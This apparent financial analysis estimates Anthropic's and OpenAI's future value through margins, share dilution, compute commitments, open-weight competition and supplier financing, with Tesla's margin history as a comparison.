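A company with $1 trillion of yearly revenue earns $300 billion at a 30% net margin and $100 billion at 10%. Under the assumptions Damodaran used for Anthropic in August 2026, a buyer who expects that revenue in ten years can pay about $1.67 trillion for the company today at a 30% margin, but only $560 billion at 10%.

Issuing new shares can lower both figures. If the number of shares grows 3% a year, someone who owns 1% of the company now will own about 0.74% after ten years. If the company gets nothing for those new shares, its current shareholders' claim is worth $1.24 trillion at the higher margin and $410 billion at the lower one.

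### What new shares cost existing owners

Companies usually get something in return for new shares. In its November 2026 listing, Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion shares at $83 each, including those that seven technology companies bought privately. The sale reduced the earlier owners' stake to 89.4%, but it also brought the company $117.6 billion in cash before fees, with $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from the private sale. If $83 was a fair price, the earlier owners lost no money through the sale.

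The shares a company gives its staff replace wages but bring in no cash. Standard accounts already count these awards as a cost, so an analyst who starts from standard profit and then subtracts the dilution counts the same cost twice. "Adjusted" profit leaves the awards out, so an analyst who starts from it and ignores the dilution omits the cost.

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter excluded $2 billion of charges for matching staff donations and share-based pay of roughly $1 billion (6% of revenue). OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion, or 26% of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

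Past share awards and convertible securities can also dilute shareholders. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares, or roughly 18 billion fully diluted. If all the extra shares are issued, today's owners will keep about 74% of their present stake, the same result as ten years of 3% annual dilution. Future awards would dilute them further.

Tesla's early shareholders have already been diluted. The number of shares more than doubled between March 2014 and December 2026, so the share price rose only 25-fold while revenue rose more than fiftyfold.

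### Anthropic's computing costs

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, then rose to 58% in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as attributing that quarter's operating loss to both the donation charges and expensive short-term computing. Without the donations, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

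Anthropic is still far from a 30% net margin. If tax takes a quarter of profit, a 30% net margin requires a 40% operating margin. Anthropic's costs other than computing and donations were 33% of revenue in the third quarter. If they stayed at that level, computing would have to fall to 27% of revenue. If growth brought them down to 20%, computing could take 40%. A 10% net margin is much closer, since computing could take 53% of revenue even if the other costs stayed at 33%.

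Most of Anthropic's computing spending doesn't go toward serving customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in those six months, by Sacra's figures, and much of the difference probably went to developing new models.

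By that count, Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is about 85%. Before the prospectus, PitchBook estimated 44%. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also put the margin at 44% and thought it had to reach 70% to justify a $2 trillion price. The estimates probably differ so much because they include different amounts of computing in the cost of serving customers.

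Customers today seem to leave for a better model within months, so Anthropic has to keep training new ones, and research is as much a running cost as electricity. The 85% is therefore a poor guide to future profit. It would be a better guide if Anthropic could cut back on research once it had a good enough model, as optimists may expect.

### Commitments of $900 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's future computing commitments range from about $517 billion to $901 billion, mostly because the company kept signing contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the lowest total, which The Information counted in early September. After the first version of the prospectus appeared in late October, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn published totals of up to $567 billion and $750 billion, respectively. Kahn's total included chip leases. EconoTimes'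 *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the highest total from the 10 November version of the prospectus.

The breakdown matters more than the total. The last two rows of the table come from the 2 November version, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
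| --- | --- |
| Due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including the first row | $451.6 billion |
| Due later, mostly from 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion |
| Included in the total, but cancellable or conditional | $213.8 billion |
| Expected payments outside the total | $150 billion to $175 billion |

Anthropic can end some of its spending commitments early. In one of its contracts with SpaceX, it agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Other contracts require Anthropic to pay even for computing it doesn't use.

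The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion, Anthropic will take in about $122 billion over that year. The committed payments would then equal 58% of revenue, the same share that computing costs took up in the third quarter. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic can spread a payment over several years in its accounts and may buy more computing than it has committed to.

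Fixed payments make profit very sensitive to revenue. Suppose Anthropic takes in $122 billion, pays $70.7 billion for computing and spends 20% of revenue on everything else. Its operating profit is $27 billion, a margin of 22%. If revenue is a fifth lower and the computing bill doesn't change, profit falls by almost three-quarters, to $7 billion. If revenue is a fifth higher, profit rises to $46 billion, though serving the extra customers would probably require more computing.

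Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic itself has committed to. Kahn reports that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. The company now offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which makes its revenue safer but less profitable.

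Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a growth scenario it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts after that, when its forecasts were presumably much higher. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the margin of safety is still as wide.

Anthropic looks unlikely to face a cash crisis soon. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the listing brought in another $117.6 billion. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate.

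### OpenAI's costs and losses

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its losses have since grown more slowly than its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the results for the last two quarters. The costs below are revenue plus the loss.

| OpenAI, adjusted | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
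| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Operating margin | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's margin improved by 41 percentage points, but every extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra costs. If that ratio continued, the margin would keep improving towards −24% and the company would never make a profit. To break even, OpenAI needs costs to rise much more slowly than revenue.

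OpenAI plans to spend a lot more first. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company told investors in February to expect about $600 billion in computing costs, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation. It still expects to use up $278 billion in cash.

### Whether AI companies can keep their prices high

AI companies can keep a large margin only if customers continue to pay much more than the cost of computing. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

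Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Whether Opus is worth its higher price depends on how much a failure costs the customer. Suppose a task costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo. Opus costs $9 more per task but fails 15% of the time instead of 35%, so it is the better purchase if each failure costs more than $45, which is less than many companies pay for an hour of a programmer's time.

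Customers who can spot failures easily can also try Ergo first and send Opus only the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails. Their average cost falls from $10 to $4.50 a task, and Anthropic's revenue from them falls by 65%.

Some businesses seem to be looking for cheaper models and choosing more carefully which tasks justify the expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic would probably have come close to breaking even in the third quarter without its price cuts and discounts, although lower prices may have increased usage.

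Large customers can bargain for more. Anthropic's top five pay an average of about $3.4 billion a year each at the third-quarter rate.

The main counterargument is that businesses seldom switch AI providers. A company that has built Claude into its software has to retest and adapt that software before it can use another model, and Gerut reports the common view that business customers are more loyal than individual subscribers. Anthropic's existing customers have also multiplied their spending. But Damodaran points out that nobody has fully tested their loyalty.

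The third quarter was a partial test of customers' loyalty, which looked limited. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models were less competitive, while OpenAI cut prices, released new models and doubled its business with companies, according to 金融界. Some of OpenAI's gains may have come from new customers or from businesses that use both companies' models. Still, customers who pay for the best model have a reason to leave whenever another company makes a better one.

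An AI company can charge high prices and still earn little if it has to spend most of the money on staying ahead. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin dropped below 35%, compared with the 40% to 50% that its May valuation assumed. The effect is so large because research and staff costs don't shrink with the margin. A company with a gross margin of 45% and other costs of 30% of revenue keeps 15% of revenue. If its gross margin falls to 35% while revenue and other costs stay the same, it keeps 5%.

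### Tesla's margin in 2022 and now

Tesla's operating profit has fallen sharply since 2022, even though its revenue has grown. In 2022 it made an operating profit of $13.7 billion on revenue of $81.5 billion, a margin of 16.8%, according to its annual report. In the third quarter of 2026 the margin was 2.6%. Annualized, that quarter's revenue was 38% higher than 2022's and its operating profit was almost 80% lower.

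Tesla chose some of this decline by spending more on research and development, mostly for AI and robots. That spending rose from 3.8% of revenue in 2022 to 9.8% in the third quarter of 2026, which accounts for 6 of the 14 percentage points. If robotaxis succeed, shareholders may come to see the increase as a good investment.

Lower car prices probably explain most of the rest. In 2022 Tesla had more orders than it could fill. Demand then weakened, rivals brought out more electric cars, and Tesla cut prices repeatedly to keep its factories busy. Its car sales revenue per delivery fell from about $51,000 in 2022 to about $40,500 in 2024. Materials also became cheaper, but not enough to offset the drop in revenue per car.

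Tesla has also lost income from regulatory credits, which cost it almost nothing to produce and which it sells to carmakers that miss emissions or fuel-economy standards. American carmakers have had less reason to buy the credits since 2025, when Congress removed the fines for missing fuel-economy standards.

In 2021 Damodaran thought Tesla's share price required a margin above 20%, and the company came close to that the next year. Investors who assumed the 2022 margin would last would have expected about $19 billion of operating profit from today's revenue, but the actual figure is $2.9 billion. One good year is weak evidence of a company's long-run margin, especially when customers are waiting for the product. Anthropic's best quarter so far also came when customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

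### How a high share price can help create revenue

A high share price lets a company raise money while giving up less of its ownership to new shareholders. Tesla sold new shares in February, September and December 2020 for a total of about $12.3 billion, and those shares made up less than 4% of the company. If Tesla had raised the same sum at its market capitalisation at the end of 2019, the new shares would have made up about 14%.

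Tesla could have paid for its new factories and equipment without the $12.3 billion from share sales. It spent slightly more than that on them over the next two years, when it opened plants in Texas and Germany, but its operations generated about $26 billion of cash in the same period. The share sales mainly protected Tesla against a bad year, which was valuable because it had come close to running out of money not long before.

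SpaceX and Anthropic depended more clearly on their share prices. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX hoped to raise about $75 billion, four times its 2025 revenue, by selling about 4% of the company at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. The same money would have bought 44% if investors had valued SpaceX at five times its 2025 revenue before the sale.

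The $117.6 billion Anthropic raised would pay for about 20 months of its committed computing. Anthropic gave up 10.6% of its shares to raise it, but would have given up about 24% at its February valuation of $380 billion. Computing shortages have held back Anthropic's sales, so the high share price probably helps bring about some of the revenue it is based on.

Selling overpriced shares can make a company stronger, but the new shareholders pay for this advantage. If Anthropic's shares were worth $41.50 each before the listing, half the offer price, new shareholders would have paid $117.6 billion for a stake worth about $65 billion, and the earlier owners would have gained the other $52 billion.

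When a company's share price falls, its existing owners have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money. If OpenAI raised the whole $278 billion it expects to use up by selling shares at its target valuation of $1.25 trillion, existing owners would give up about 18% of the company. At half that valuation, they would give up 31%. OpenAI might then buy less computing, which would reduce the revenue investors had expected and could lower the share price again.

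Rivals can also raise money cheaply. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have all raised enormous sums to build competing models, and some of that money pays for price cuts that lower everyone's margins.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the AI companies' money comes from the businesses that sell them chips and computing. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, along with computing agreements with both companies (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Nvidia had earlier planned to invest up to $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

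Suppose OpenAI spends the whole $30 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has its cash back, owns $30 billion of OpenAI shares and reports $30 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's 56% net margin, this revenue adds about $17 billion to its profit. If investors expected this profit every year and valued it at Nvidia's present multiple of 30, it would add about $500 billion to Nvidia's market capitalisation. But the sales continue only if OpenAI finds other money to pay for them.

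If OpenAI's customers don't spend enough, Nvidia loses part of its investment and some of its future sales at the same time, and investors may value its remaining profit less highly. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had similar losses after 2000, when young phone companies that had borrowed from them to buy equipment went bankrupt.

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about 14% of one year of Nvidia's revenue, so most of its sales must have other sources, though many of the other buyers also depend on AI spending. Because Nvidia bought shares instead of making a loan, OpenAI never has to repay the money and can't default on it in a bad year.

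Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon, which has opened a credit line to it that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. InterCapital, an investment firm, says Amazon would also invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That investment would cover at most a quarter of the spending, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.
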